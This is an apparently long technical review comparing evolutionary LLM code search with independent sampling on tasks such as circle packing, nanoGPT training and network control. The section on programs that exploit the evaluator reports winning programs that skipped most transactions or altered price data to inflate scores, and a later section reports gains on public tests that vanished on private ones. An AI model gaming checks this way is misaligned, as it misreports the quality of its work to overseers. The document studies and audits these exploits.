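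A small percentage can also be a large difference in circle packing, where AlphaEvolve improved on the previous record by less than 0.1%. A gap of 4% is roughly the distance from the best known scores, near 2.636, to 2.541, the score of the five-by-five grid with one small extra circle. The best of several thousand independent programs therefore probably scored about as well as that grid, and the last doubling of the number of samples improved the result by 0.00%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better at independent sampling in Gideoni and colleagues' experiment, scoring more than 2.626 with at most 2,000 programs, so this plateau depends on the model and setup as much as on the problem.

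On the Heilbronn problem, the last doubling of independent samples raised the score by 1.37%. If every further doubling added as much, closing the 23% gap with the sequence would take about 15 doublings, or more than 200 million programs. The extrapolation is crude, but it indicates that independent sampling would not reach the sequence's score with any realistic number of samples. Oved and colleagues explain this by a long path of improvements, along which editing a good program keeps raising the score.

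The comparison also ends when the independent samples run out, at 28 to 48 million tokens, about a fifth of the way through the recorded search. The search scores were still rising at that point, so the search's leads over independent sampling are probably lower bounds.

The lead also varies with the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it was 17 to 26% on the Heilbronn problem and 1 to 7% on circle packing, similar to the earlier results. With gemini-2.5-flash, it was 53 to 59% on Cloudcast, where gpt-5-mini had shown almost no lead. The sixfold price gap is not universal either. In the nine-bounds experiment, ShinkaEvolve's programs cost slightly less in dollars than independent samples, perhaps because it used cheaper models.

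### Programs that exploit the evaluator

Before Oved and colleagues checked the winning programs, the largest lead in their data was on transaction scheduling, where AdaEvolve scored 5.06 times as high as independent sampling. The task is to order three workloads of 100 database transactions each so that they finish quickly. The score is 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan), where the makespan is the total time the schedule takes.

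The evaluator checked that the program's list contained no repeated or invalid entries, but not that it contained every transaction. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction per workload and left out the other 297. Its makespan was 46, for a score of 21,277. EvoX's best program scheduled all 300, with a makespan of 227 and a score of 4,386. OpenEvolve's best program left out about 45 transactions from one workload.

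Counting tokens did not expose the exploit, because AdaEvolve had found it early and with few tokens. To detect it, Oved and colleagues had to rerun the programs and count the transactions. When they applied the same check to both sides, AdaEvolve's lead fell from 406% to 2% and OpenEvolve's from 14% to 2%, while EvoX's stayed at 4%.

Sequential search is especially vulnerable to this kind of error because a program that exploits the evaluator becomes a parent of later candidates, whereas in independent sampling it is one bad program among thousands. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the exploit, as did more than a third of all candidates. Running more searches and keeping the best result makes it more likely that at least one finds the loophole. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs had a winner that skipped nearly everything, but those two determined its reported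 best score.

Other evaluators had different gaps. Cloudcast's evaluator calculated a plan's cost from price data that the submitted program could alter, and rerunning the program reproduced the false price. Oved and colleagues found this only by comparing the program's network with the real one. PRISM's evaluator accepted programs that served 2% of requests, and Oved and colleagues excluded such programs from the start. The evaluators for circle packing and the Heilbronn problem check the complete output, and the audit found no exploits in them.

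A stricter evaluator usually takes longer to run. For the uncertainty inequality, the AlphaEvolve team could use fast floating-point arithmetic, which let some false results through, or slower exact arithmetic. Noise can also mislead a search, as Gideoni and colleagues found when they used these methods to design agent scaffolds. Picking the highest-scoring program out of thousands tends to favor programs that the evaluator scores wrongly, so researchers need to audit a large lead before counting it as evidence for editing.

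### Many starts or long runs

Oved and colleagues used their recorded runs to calculate the expected best score for every combination of up to 40 runs and 200 iterations, so that they could compare ways of dividing a budget between fresh starts and longer runs.

With a budget of about 800 proposals on PRISM, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. Longer runs weren't always better, since even with 8,000 proposals available, EvoX's best result on PRISM came from 32 runs of 60 iterations.

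Restarts also help some strategies much more than others. On Cloudcast, going from one run to 40 raised EvoX's expected best score by 53% and moved it from last place to first, while AdaEvolve gained only 6% and lost its lead. In circle packing, an average OpenEvolve run ended at 2.547, close to the score of the grid with one extra circle, while the best of 40 runs averaged 2.623. Many runs presumably got stuck near that grid, and a fresh start gave the search another chance to avoid it.

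In the nine-bounds experiment, sequential conditioned sampling divided its budget among up to six fresh starts, while ShinkaEvolve used its whole budget on one run. Some of the difference in their results may come from that division and not from how they select programs. Nobody yet knows how to predict the best division for a new task, since Oved and colleagues could identify it only after completing all the runs.

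### Several programs in one response

Search proposals are expensive largely because the same long prompt is sent repeatedly. *TurboEvolve* reduces this expense by requesting several different programs in one response. It starts with five, then requests more when recent attempts have not improved the archive and fewer when every attempt succeeds. Compared with OpenEvolve at the same number of evaluated programs, it cut model fees by 71% on average over eight tasks and two models, and scored better in 13 of 16 cases.

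The most informative control replaces each joint request with separate requests for one program each. All the requests in a group contain the same parent and archive, and no scores come back until the group is complete. On the uncertainty inequality, where lower is better, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.3306 after 797 programs with joint requests and 0.3474 after 798 with separate requests. Programs written together were therefore more useful than the same number written separately. At equal tokens, the joint version could test about four times as many programs, and its average bound was 5.8 to 6.6% lower.

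When the model writes several programs in one response, the earlier ones are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. This is in effect a short sequence inside a single generation, without feedback from the evaluator. Separate samples are therefore not the strongest use of single generations, and a search that beats them may not beat a model that writes several deliberately different programs at once. The control doesn't settle this, because both versions were part of a longer evolutionary search. It also covers only one task and one model.

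Seven programs from one response still produce an improvement less often than seven independent tries would. In 495 requests for seven circle-packing programs each, the first program was an improvement 9.1% of the time, and at least one of the seven was an improvement 32.7% of the time. Seven independent tries, each with a 9.1% chance, would have produced at least one improvement 49% of the time. Either the later programs are weaker or the seven tend to fail together. The extra programs were much more helpful in avoiding complete failure, since at least one program was valid in 91.1% of the responses, while the first was valid in only 14.5%.

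## Training code and network control: tasks where building on earlier programs won

Independent sampling matched a full evolutionary system on four of nine mathematical bounds but fell behind almost immediately in an experiment on code that trains a language model. Zitong Yang's Stanford dissertation, *Continually self-improving AI*, describes the experiment in a chapter that draws on *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

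### Changes to a training script

The experiment starts from nanoGPT, a short program that trains a language model with 124 million weights. Proposals can change anything about the training, from the network's design to its hyperparameters, which are settings a person normally chooses beforehand. The learning rate, for example, determines how far each training step moves the weights. The evaluator trains the model for 25 minutes and measures its validation loss, which is lower when the model predicts unseen text better. The original program's loss is 3.255.

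A frozen model describes an idea in words, then turns the description into a patch. Later prompts contain earlier ideas and their results, but every new program is the original plus a single patch, so proposals don't inherit code from each other.

The first batch consists of 80 independent ideas. For half of the new ideas in the second batch, the model receives earlier successes and instructions to combine their strengths. For the other half, it receives a random selection of earlier ideas and instructions to propose something completely different. Later batches shift towards combining earlier successes.

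Using GPT-5, Si and colleagues compared the first three batches of the search with the best of 80, 160 and 240 independent ideas. The two methods were about level after the first batch, when the search had only generated independent ideas, but the search was significantly ahead from the second batch on. The paper shows these scores only in a chart, but its results for Claude Opus 4.5 indicate the size of the gap. The best of 50 independent ideas reached a loss of 3.237, a reduction of 0.018, while the search reached 3.141 within ten batches, a reduction of 0.114. However, the search had 800 tries, 16 times as many.

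The comparison with GPT-5 matches the number of ideas but not the number of tokens, and the search uses longer prompts. This probably matters less than it did for the mathematical problems, because testing each idea also takes eight GPUs for 25 minutes. A more serious weakness is that the model is explicitly prompted for combinations in the search, but presumably not when it generates independent ideas. Independent sampling might do better if the model were prompted for a dozen changes at once.

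The best ideas were all combinations:

| Model | Lowest loss | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.141 | Wider layers with learned gates, extra connections that skip four or eight layers, separate input and output embeddings, retuned learning rate and weight decay, weight averaging |
| GPT-5 | 3.170 | Layers with learned gates, learned scaling of each layer's contribution, different optimiser settings for three groups of weights, weight averaging |
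| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.208 | Weight decay and gradient limits that change partway through training, retuned learning rate, weight averaging |

Weight averaging, a familiar trick, means testing the model with a running average of its weights instead of the final ones. When Si and colleagues drew 128 independent ideas from another model, Qwen3-30B, 51 included either weight averaging or one particular change of normalisation. A single generation is much less likely to contain all the changes in Opus's best idea, with settings that work together. Opus described that idea as a small step that made the strengths of the skip connections learnable and started them at values that had already worked.

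The paper lists seven simpler ideas from Opus, which scored between 3.239 and 3.252. The best combination improved on the original program about seven times as much as the best of these ideas did. But Si and colleagues did not remove the combined changes one at a time, so it isn't clear whether their gains add up or two or three changes account for most of the improvement.

Selection also had many poor results to discard. GPT-5's ideas for new algorithms averaged a loss of 3.894, far worse than the original program's, although GPT-5's best result came from this group.

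In a second task, proposals changed how a model learns to solve maths problems, and there were fewer improvements to combine. The original program reached 48.0% accuracy, and the best of 50 independent ideas from Sonnet reached 60.4%. In its search, Sonnet found that a simpler training objective worked better, tuned the settings around it, and reached 69.4% in the third batch, with no improvement after that. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment reached 68.8%.

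On nanoGPT, the search far outperformed independent sampling but remained well short of the best human result. Opus's best program reached a loss of 3.28 in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 minutes for the original program and 2.1 minutes for the human record.

### Controllers for a mobile network

Mobile networks can divide their radio capacity into slices, each with its own service guarantee. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, a frozen model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes Python programs that control how much capacity each slice gets. The main simulation has four slices with guaranteed speeds, and any remaining capacity goes to other traffic. Even with perfect reception, the four guarantees need 80 points of capacity, but the controller can give them only 70. As reception changes, it must keep choosing which guarantee to miss, using measurements that arrive one step late.

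The score rewards each guarantee met, penalises each one missed, and adds a smaller reward for other traffic. During the search, a program's score is its worst result on 16 traces, which are simulated sequences of reception conditions. The table gives the final programs' average score on 200 new traces. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals.

| Method | Starting program's search score | Average on new traces | Standard deviation |
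|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | – | 0.158 | 0.160 |
| Evolution from scratch | – | 0.327 | 0.192 |
| Evolution from a fixed-threshold rule | −0.048 | 0.529 | 0.219 |
| Evolution from a simple greedy rule | 0.204 | 0.608 | 0.081 |
| Evolution from a prompted program | 0.297 | 0.436 | 0.104 |
| Evolution from an expert's rule | 0.541 | 0.677 | 0.045 |
| Evolution from an earlier evolved program | 0.678 | 0.712 | 0.007 |

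Evolution from scratch scored twice as high as prompting alone, but the runs varied so much that the gap is only about 2.1 standard errors. That is suggestive but not decisive. Both methods did much worse than the expert's rule, which scored 0.613 without any evolution.

The gains were larger when editing started from supplied programs, but those programs also gave the model information. The fixed-threshold rule scored below zero, yet its code contained the formula that links reception to speed, which the task prompt left out. A fair test of editing from this rule against prompting would give both methods the formula. The starting score was also a poor guide to the result. The greedy rule scored lower than the prompted program but led to better controllers, perhaps because it was 40 lines long instead of 134.

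Prompting alone gained little after the first draws, partly because the best score rises slowly as independent draws are added. If scores followed a normal distribution, the best of 16 draws would average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 64 about 2.3. The last 48 draws, three quarters of the budget, would add only about half a standard deviation.

A simpler version of the task, with one guaranteed slice, suggests another reason. The best fixed division of capacity scores 0.930, but a controller can beat it by giving up on the guarantee when reception is too poor for any amount of capacity to meet it. The best of 144 programs from prompting alone scored 0.905, below the fixed division. Evolution found a program that scored 0.940.

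Without feedback, the model could propose giving up on the guarantee. When the prompt stated the facts about the network confidently, 13 of 20 initial programs included such a rule, compared with 3 of 20 when the wording was hedged. But no wording produced a correct threshold for applying the rule. The right threshold depends on how the simulated network behaves, and test results provide information about that behavior that repeated prompting doesn't. Still, 144 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 2% per sample.

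Evolution also missed at least one easy improvement. One evolved controller was coded as if good reception gave 12 megabits per second for each point of capacity, five times the true maximum. The researchers corrected one number in its code, and its search score rose from 0.323 to 0.726, above the 0.681 that evolution averaged when it started from the best supplied program.

In the simpler version, a method without a language model did at least as well as evolution. Five small neural networks, each trained with reinforcement learning for a million simulator steps, averaged 0.953. The evolved program's main advantage was that people could read and correct it.

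### Editing code or tuning settings

The same question arises for training code, where many successful edits only change a number. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a language model repeatedly edits the training script of a model with about 50 million weights. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with standard hyperparameter tuning methods.

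The researchers gave nine methods 24 hours of GPU time each and ran every method three times. Each trial trained the small model for five minutes. The code-editing model received the best script so far and the history of earlier trials, and could change anything in the script. The classical methods could change only 14 settings. Software extracted these settings from the script, but the researchers chose their allowed ranges.

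Tree-structured Parzen estimation (TPE) chooses each new trial using a model of which settings have produced good results. CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes that distribution towards the settings that scored better. The scores are validation bits per byte, another measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The original script scores about 0.991.

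| Method | What it can change | Average best score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model choosing settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| Language model editing code (Qwen3.5-27B) | Whole script | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| Language model editing code (Claude Opus 4.6) | Whole script | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
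| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Centaur (CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6) | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |

Code editing with Opus is better described as tied with TPE, the best classical method, because their results differ by only 0.0002, about a tenth of the standard deviation. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing falls short even with Opus. TPE also doesn't require paying for a frontier model. The best result came from Centaur, a hybrid in which CMA-ES runs the search and the language model can replace its suggestion in 30% of trials.

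The experiment has no control in which the model always edits the original script, so it doesn't show how much the sequence of code edits helped. Among the methods that only change settings, which use no language model, learning from earlier results helped a great deal. Random search, which samples independently, improved on the original script by 0.004, while TPE, which uses earlier results to choose new settings, improved on it by 0.014 with fewer trials.

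But access to earlier results is not enough. The language model that chose among the same 14 settings also received the full history, yet it did worse than random search. It made very small changes and settled early in a narrow region. TPE took steps about seven times as large on average and still avoided most settings that would exhaust memory.

*Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes a different autoresearch set-up. A language model working alone made larger changes, including a new sparse memory component, but its score levelled off near 0.956. A search that also used a statistical model to predict the scores of untested proposals reached 0.934.

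TPE did much worse when the task called for changing more than settings. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) adapted autoresearch to nine goals, such as making the model smaller or faster without making its predictions much worse. With about 100 trials per goal, TPE ranked last of seven methods. It reduced the number of weights from 50.3 million to 26.4 million, while the researchers' simplest language-model method, using Claude Opus 5, reduced it to 15.2 million. One way to save weights is to store a single layer and apply it eight times, which requires changing the code.

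This simple method keeps one program, tries one change at a time and accepts the change if it helps. It ranked second overall with both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, ahead of several more elaborate systems. Again, there was no comparison with independent sampling, so the result supports simple selection more than building edits in sequence.

### Why these tasks may favour a sequence

None of these studies varied the features of a task to find out when a sequence of edits helps, so the explanation below is inferred from a handful of cases.

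The most important feature of these tasks is probably that their improvements are separable, like those in the six-change program. The winning nanoGPT ideas seem to contain several such improvements. Chen, Ge and colleagues tested something similar by starting new searches from programs that earlier searches had optimised for another goal. Gains from different searches often combine, but not always. One search started from a program with few weights and cut the computation per token by 34% without adding any weights. Another kept an earlier saving in computation and made text generation eight times faster. In a third case, training became 21% faster but the number of weights rose by 25%.

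Graded scores help too, but the nine mathematical bounds also have them, so they can't explain why these tasks differ from the bounds. A working starting program doesn't explain the nanoGPT result either, because the independent ideas were also patches to the original program. In network control, evolution started from scratch and still did better than prompting alone. A good start probably makes valid proposals more likely under either method.

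A better explanation for the difference from mathematics may be where the tuning happens. A program for packing circles can run its own optimiser and test thousands of arrangements before it returns an answer, so one generation can contain a long numerical search. A training script gets one run of a few minutes, and a network controller can't test thresholds in the simulator before the evaluator scores it, so good values have to come from the results of earlier proposals.

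Researchers could test this on nanoGPT by tuning each independently written script with a short round of TPE before comparing it with the search. If independent sampling then caught up, the sequence's advantage would come mostly from tuning numerical settings. If it still lagged, building on earlier ideas would be the more likely cause.

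## What long chains of edits contain

Several research groups have examined the edits in long searches to learn whether the searches accumulated ideas or mostly tuned numbers, which is impossible to tell from a final score. The simplest case is a chain without selection, where the software keeps every valid edit, so only the model determines how the code changes.

### Three hundred edits without selection

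Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had language models edit a program 300 times in a row and kept every valid edit, whether or not it improved anything. The programs steer an agent around a grid. Their language is tiny, with conditions, loops, sequences, three logical operators, four kinds of sensor check and four actions. A program adapted from one of the paper's examples is:

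```
PROGN(IF(IS_HAZARD(FORWARD), TURN_RIGHT, MOVE_FORWARD),
      WHILE(NOT(IS_RESOURCE(FORWARD)), TURN_LEFT))
```

PROGN runs its parts in order. The agent turns right if there is a hazard ahead and otherwise moves forward. It then keeps turning left until it faces a resource. To separate structure from surface detail, the researchers reduce every program to a skeleton:

```
PROGN(IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION),
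      WHILE(BOOL(PRED(DIR)), ACTION))
```

Changing TURN_LEFT to TURN_RIGHT gives a new program with the same skeleton, while removing the loop or adding a second condition gives a new skeleton. This skeleton fits 9,216 programs, so a chain of edits could produce a new program at every step without changing the skeleton.

The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to produce 150 chains, one for each pairing of 50 instruction wordings with three starting programs. Another 150 chains used a classical method from genetic programming, which picks a random point in the program's syntax tree and replaces everything below it with randomly generated code. The researchers then repeated four of the wordings 30 times each. The table gives the average number of different programs and skeletons per chain.

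| Source of the edits | Programs | Skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | about 270 | about 143 |
| Model, "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Model, "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Model, "slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
| Model, "a small mutation applied" | 52 | 1.7 |

Most wordings gave results like the last three. In 87% of the 150 model chains, the program had fewer than 20 different skeletons over 300 edits, so more than 93% of the edits produced a skeleton that had already appeared. New programs typically became rare after the first 50 to 100 edits. One chain alternated between two programs for most of its length.

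The random chains also returned to an old skeleton about half the time, so some of the repetition comes from the language being small. The comparison favours random replacement, which can rewrite most of a program in one step, while several of the model's instructions were to make small changes. In most chains, though, even 300 small changes did not add up to a large one.

The effect depends heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six different programs in 300 edits, all with the same skeleton. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 different programs and 225 skeletons, more than random replacement did. Reasoning also increased variety for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. But each combination of model and wording had only one chain, so the ranking of models is uncertain.

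In the six-change example, every missing change had a one-in-twenty chance at each proposal. If a model keeps swapping the same few commands, the chance of a structural change may be close to zero, and further proposals then add very little. (A chain that never leaves its first skeleton also breaks the assumption behind SMCEvolve's guarantee that repeated edits forget their starting program.)

It's unclear how far this carries over to real searches. Models have seen far more Python than code in this small language, and their edits to Python may be more varied. Gurkan and colleagues also compared only the programs' text, although two programs with the same skeleton can behave very differently. Selection also matters because it changes which program the model edits next. The researchers think it might push a chain out of its usual forms, but they didn't test this.

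### Several edits without a test in between

Two comparisons from September 2026 tested whether a model does better when it makes a requested change in several steps instead of all at once. In both, the model could see the updated file after each step but got no test results.

Andrejev (2026), in *Diffs vs. Whole Files*, used about 1,790 tasks in Flutter, a toolkit for building apps. Two small models, with 98 million and 494 million weights, each had one version that rewrote the whole file and another that made up to 20 search-and-replace edits, one at a time. A file passed if the standard analyser for the Dart language found no fault in it, which is a weaker test than running the program.

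| Model | Tasks | Whole file | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 million weights | All | 80.2% | 34.7% |
| 98 million weights | Clean stepwise runs only | 82.1% | 57.2% |
| 494 million weights | All | 90.0% | 50.1% |
| 494 million weights | Clean stepwise runs only | 92.4% | 80.0% |

A run is clean if it finished normally and each of its edits matched exactly one place in the file. When an edit matched several places, the software changed the first one, which was often wrong. Runs that finished normally but had at least one such edit passed only 12% of the time for the smaller model and 18% for the larger. Much of the gap therefore comes from the way the software applied the edits. When the comparison covers only clean runs and the same tasks, the gap shrinks from 45.5 to 24.9 points and from 39.9 to 12.4, although Andrejev writes that it grows.

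The rest of the gap is consistent with errors accumulating over successive edits. Stepwise runs took about nine edits on average. If each edit had a 7 to 8% chance of breaking the file and no later edit repaired it, half of the files would pass after nine edits, as they did for the larger model. A language model also graded the results without being told how each was produced. It rated the stepwise version higher in roughly 10 to 18% of tasks that took up to six edits, and almost never in tasks that took 14 or more.

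However, Andrejev trained a separate version of the model for each format instead of using one frozen model for both. The stepwise version had about ten times as much training text. The result is evidence about how to train small models as well as about chains of edits.

*How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared one-shot and stepwise editing using the same model. A diffusion language model fills in masked positions in a text over several passes, instead of writing from left to right. The model received 210 requests to edit Python files, and hidden tests checked the results. In the one-shot version, the model listed all its replacements together. In the stepwise version, the software applied the first replacement that matched exactly one place in the file, discarded the others and sent the updated file back to the model, for up to five rounds.

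| Requests | Number | One shot | One round | Up to five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One place to change | 68 | 48.5% | 48.5% | 36.8% |
| Several places to change | 142 | 11.3% | 5.6% | 11.3% |

Stepwise editing solved 41 requests in total, and one-shot editing solved 49. The whole difference comes from requests that needed a change in only one place, where later rounds broke files that had been correct after the first round. An evaluator that kept the best version would have prevented this.

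For requests that required changes in several places, the later rounds doubled the success rate, and 14 of the 16 successes needed more than one edit. Correct edits therefore did accumulate, but only up to the level the model reached in one generation. In 49 of the 142 cases, the first edit already broke the syntax or increased the number of changes still needed.

This model had learned to list all its edits at once, which may have disadvantaged the stepwise version. When Tao and colleagues told it to make exactly one edit per round, 53% of the runs failed because it proposed more than one.

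### What 121 recorded searches contain

In a full search, an evaluator scores every proposal. EvoTrace, the collection of recorded searches by Pelleriti and colleagues, contains 121 such runs with five language models. The tasks are six mathematical problems in Python and ten competitive programming problems in C++. The runs used OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, EvoX, and GEPA. In GEPA, the model writes down lessons from earlier attempts to guide its edits. A typical run of 100 iterations made about 134 model calls and used 2.2 million tokens.

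The winning lineages were short, with a median of six edits in mathematics and four in competitive programming, so Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that most of the budget goes to branches outside the winning lineage. They are right, but finding good edits requires trying some that fail. In the six-change example, six successful edits took 120 proposals, a ratio close to that in the mathematical runs.

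The short lineages limit how much can accumulate. A program six edits from the start can't combine dozens of separate small discoveries unless single edits contain many of them. Some edits do contain several changes. When a language model sorted all the edits into nine types, two thirds of the edits fit more than one type.

The most common type of edit was tuning, which changes numbers but not the algorithm. In mathematics, the best program in a run typically had a third more lines than the starting program but 70% more numerical constants. Other types of edit were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 1.55 times as high for edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm, and 1.61 times as high for edits that made the same computation cheaper.

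The largest figure, 3.58, is for edits that added or removed an outside library, but it is the least reliable because it rests on 104 edits and this was the one type for which the model's labels failed the check against human labels. The clearest example in the paper is an edit that brought in two numerical libraries and raised the score by 0.991. Although this edit came at iteration 94, its parent contained little more than a placeholder comment, judging by the printed diff, so the model wrote a complete program of about 120 lines in one generation.

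### Lines that return

About 30% of the lines that the edits added had appeared and been deleted earlier in the same lineage. The median gap between deletion and return was five iterations. In one run on the Heilbronn problem, the model changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old value a few iterations later, then deleted and restored it again.

The main text describes these lines as byte-identical, but according to the appendix, the count also includes lines that return with different numbers and changes to comments or spacing, so the share of exact repetitions must be lower. Some repetition is also sensible, because a search should be able to undo a change that turns out to be useless.

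Pelleriti and colleagues also found that the share of returning lines grew in 118 of the 121 runs, and they treat this as a sign that searches get trapped in their own history. The growth may be partly a statistical effect, because deleted lines accumulate throughout a run and a new line becomes more likely to match one of them even if the model's behaviour doesn't change.

Still, a search that repeats code it has already discarded tests fewer new ideas than it makes proposals. This repetition appeared with all four systems and all five models, so selection by score doesn't remove it.

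### Repeating a breakthrough

If a breakthrough depended on one very lucky generation, the same prompt should rarely produce anything as good again. Pelleriti and colleagues chose 36 moments when a run had found a new best program, and sent the saved prompt from each to a model ten more times. The resulting programs almost always ran, but they almost never matched the original's score, typically reaching 0.76 of it.

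The researchers conclude that a breakthrough's gain is broadly reproducible from its prompt, but their 0.76 figure is a fraction of the score, not of the gain. In circle packing, 0.76 of a score of 2.636 is about 2.0, which is less than the plain six-by-six grid scores. Measuring the gain would require subtracting the parent's score. Results also varied widely between edits. Replays of one circle-packing edit nearly matched the original score, while only half of the replays of another edit passed the evaluator.

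The test also starts from a prompt that already contains the results of the search. A high score would show that the last step was easy from there, as we would expect if the earlier edits had solved the difficult part of the problem. Researchers would need to compare these replays with generations from the initial prompt to find out how much the earlier edits contributed.

### Tuning one intermediate program

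The strongest evidence against long accumulation comes from an experiment on numerical settings. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of the searches. A single model call identified up to eight constants in each program, such as step sizes and cooling rates, and gave a range for each. Bayesian optimisation, which learns from earlier scores much as TPE does, then tried 24 combinations of values.

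Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs, left eight unchanged and made six worse. For 15 programs, the researchers compared the tuned score with the best score of the entire run, and the tuned score was at least as good in 13 cases. In the most extreme case, a search on the Heilbronn problem reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while one of its intermediate programs scored 0.886 after tuning.

On these tasks, one model call and 24 evaluations could therefore achieve about as much as the later part of a search. Many of the later edits either changed numbers in the code or helped no more than changing numbers would have. This supports the suspicion, raised by the nanoGPT results, that some of the benefit of a sequence of edits comes from tuning.

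The experiment doesn't show that the whole sequence was unnecessary, because the tuned programs came from the middle of a search and their structure may have depended on earlier edits. Nobody tuned programs from independent sampling. The experiment also compares a tuned intermediate program with an untuned final one. If tuning raised the final program's score too, the later edits may have improved the structure. A fair test would tune programs from the start, middle and end of a run, along with the best independent samples.

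### Gains that disappear on private tests

In the competitive programming tasks, the search used public tests, while the contest's ranking used private ones. Pelleriti and colleagues scored the starting and final programs of 30 runs on the private tests as well.

| System | Runs | Better on private tests | No change | Worse on private tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
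| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 9 | 12 | 9 |

Only nine of the 30 runs produced a program that did better on the private tests. In nine others, the program's public score rose but it did worse on the private tests. Two of EvoX's three losses were only one and three points on the contest's rating scale, but other losses were much larger. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's final program lost 1,610 points, while OpenEvolve's gained 1,606.

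When edits are accepted because they score better on a fixed set of tests, edits that only suit those tests are kept too. The public score can therefore rise steadily while the program's real quality stays the same or falls. This is harder to notice than a program that exploits a loophole, because every accepted program can be a legitimate solution. It matters less for the mathematical tasks, since the score usually measures the object the program is supposed to find.

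### Prompts, filters and archives

Changing the instruction is the easiest way to reduce repetition. In Gurkan and colleagues' chains, asking for "exploratory modifications" instead of "a small mutation" raised the average number of skeletons from 1.7 to 140. But they found that wordings with nearly the same meaning could give very different results, so they recommend testing a prompt in a chain without selection before using it in a search. Variety alone doesn't make programs better, and they did not measure scores.

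The format of the edits also matters. When deepseek-reasoner wrote edits on one competitive programming problem, 20% of the changed lines repeated earlier lines with new numbers, compared with 2% when it rewrote the complete program. Complete rewrites use more tokens, and they can break working code, as the example with six changes showed. They may be most useful when a search has stalled.

Deleted lines still returned in ShinkaEvolve, which has a novelty filter that rejects near-copies, and in OpenEvolve, which has an archive that keeps programs of different types. A filter that compares whole programs may not detect a few restored lines. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest filters that check for deleted code, or prompts that list what earlier edits removed, but they tested neither. Comparing the four systems can't isolate the effect of a filter or an archive, because the systems differ in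 many other ways.

### Combining separate lineages

A search can also make larger moves by combining programs. If one lineage has found three of six changes and another has found the other three, a search that edits one program at a time must find three changes again. This takes 60 proposals on average if each proposal has a one in twenty chance of finding a missing change. If the model can merge the two programs correctly one time in five, merging them takes five proposals on average.

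Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, built a system around this idea. It has four operations besides ordinary extension of a text:

- combination merges the contents of two candidates;
- translocation moves one useful part from one candidate into another;
- crossover joins the beginning of one candidate to the end of another;
- deletion removes a weak part from a single candidate.

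The second half of the method is a backward search, in which the model breaks the task into smaller goals, each with its own check. A candidate's score combines its result on the whole task with its average result on the smaller goals. Suppose these two parts count equally and there are two smaller goals. If programs A and B each meet a different goal but neither solves the task, each scores 0.25. The system also scores pairs, counting a goal as met if either program meets it, so A and B together score 0.5. As a result, the system tends to combine programs with complementary strengths. The checks provide a graded score where the original evaluator returns only a pass or a fail, but they help only if the model has chosen useful goals.

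Xu and colleagues also argue that recombination can reach text that ordinary generation almost never produces. The argument resembles a fact about biased coins. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, 1,000 tosses give about 900 heads, and a sequence with only 800 is so rare that nobody would expect to see one. Similarly, the probability of a long text from a language model is nearly always close to a typical value. For a text y of T steps, the typical set contains the texts for which

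|−log P(y) − H| ≤ εT,

where H is the average of −log P(y) and ε is a small constant. Xu and colleagues call this set a narrow entropy shell. Under assumptions about how tokens depend on each other, the chance that an ordinary output falls outside it shrinks exponentially with T, while a text spliced together from two separate outputs can fall outside.

This is weak support for the claim that the method finds better programs. A spliced text can be improbable just because its halves don't fit together, for example if a variable is named `r` in the first half and `radius` in the second. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the shell doesn't make a candidate correct. They also formally state only that the probability of leaving it is above zero, which is normally true of ordinary sampling too.

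The argument also covers direct splicing, which the system does not use for programs. Because pasting pieces of code together rarely works, the researchers put both programs into a prompt and have the model write the combined version. The combined program is then an ordinary generation from a new prompt. It may be very improbable given the task alone, but the same is true of any other edit to an earlier program.

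The experiments by Xu and colleagues are more informative. They added their method to ShinkaEvolve and compared it with three existing systems, all using GPT-5 with the same budget for model calls. The table shows the average and best results from three runs on circle packing and on a Heilbronn problem with 13 points in a convex region.

| System | Circle packing, average | Circle packing, best | Heilbronn, average | Heilbronn, best |
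|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 2.418 | 2.541 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| GEPA | 2.537 | 2.541 | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.478 | 2.565 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| ShinkaEvolve with the new method | 2.623 | 2.632 | 0.026 | 0.027 |

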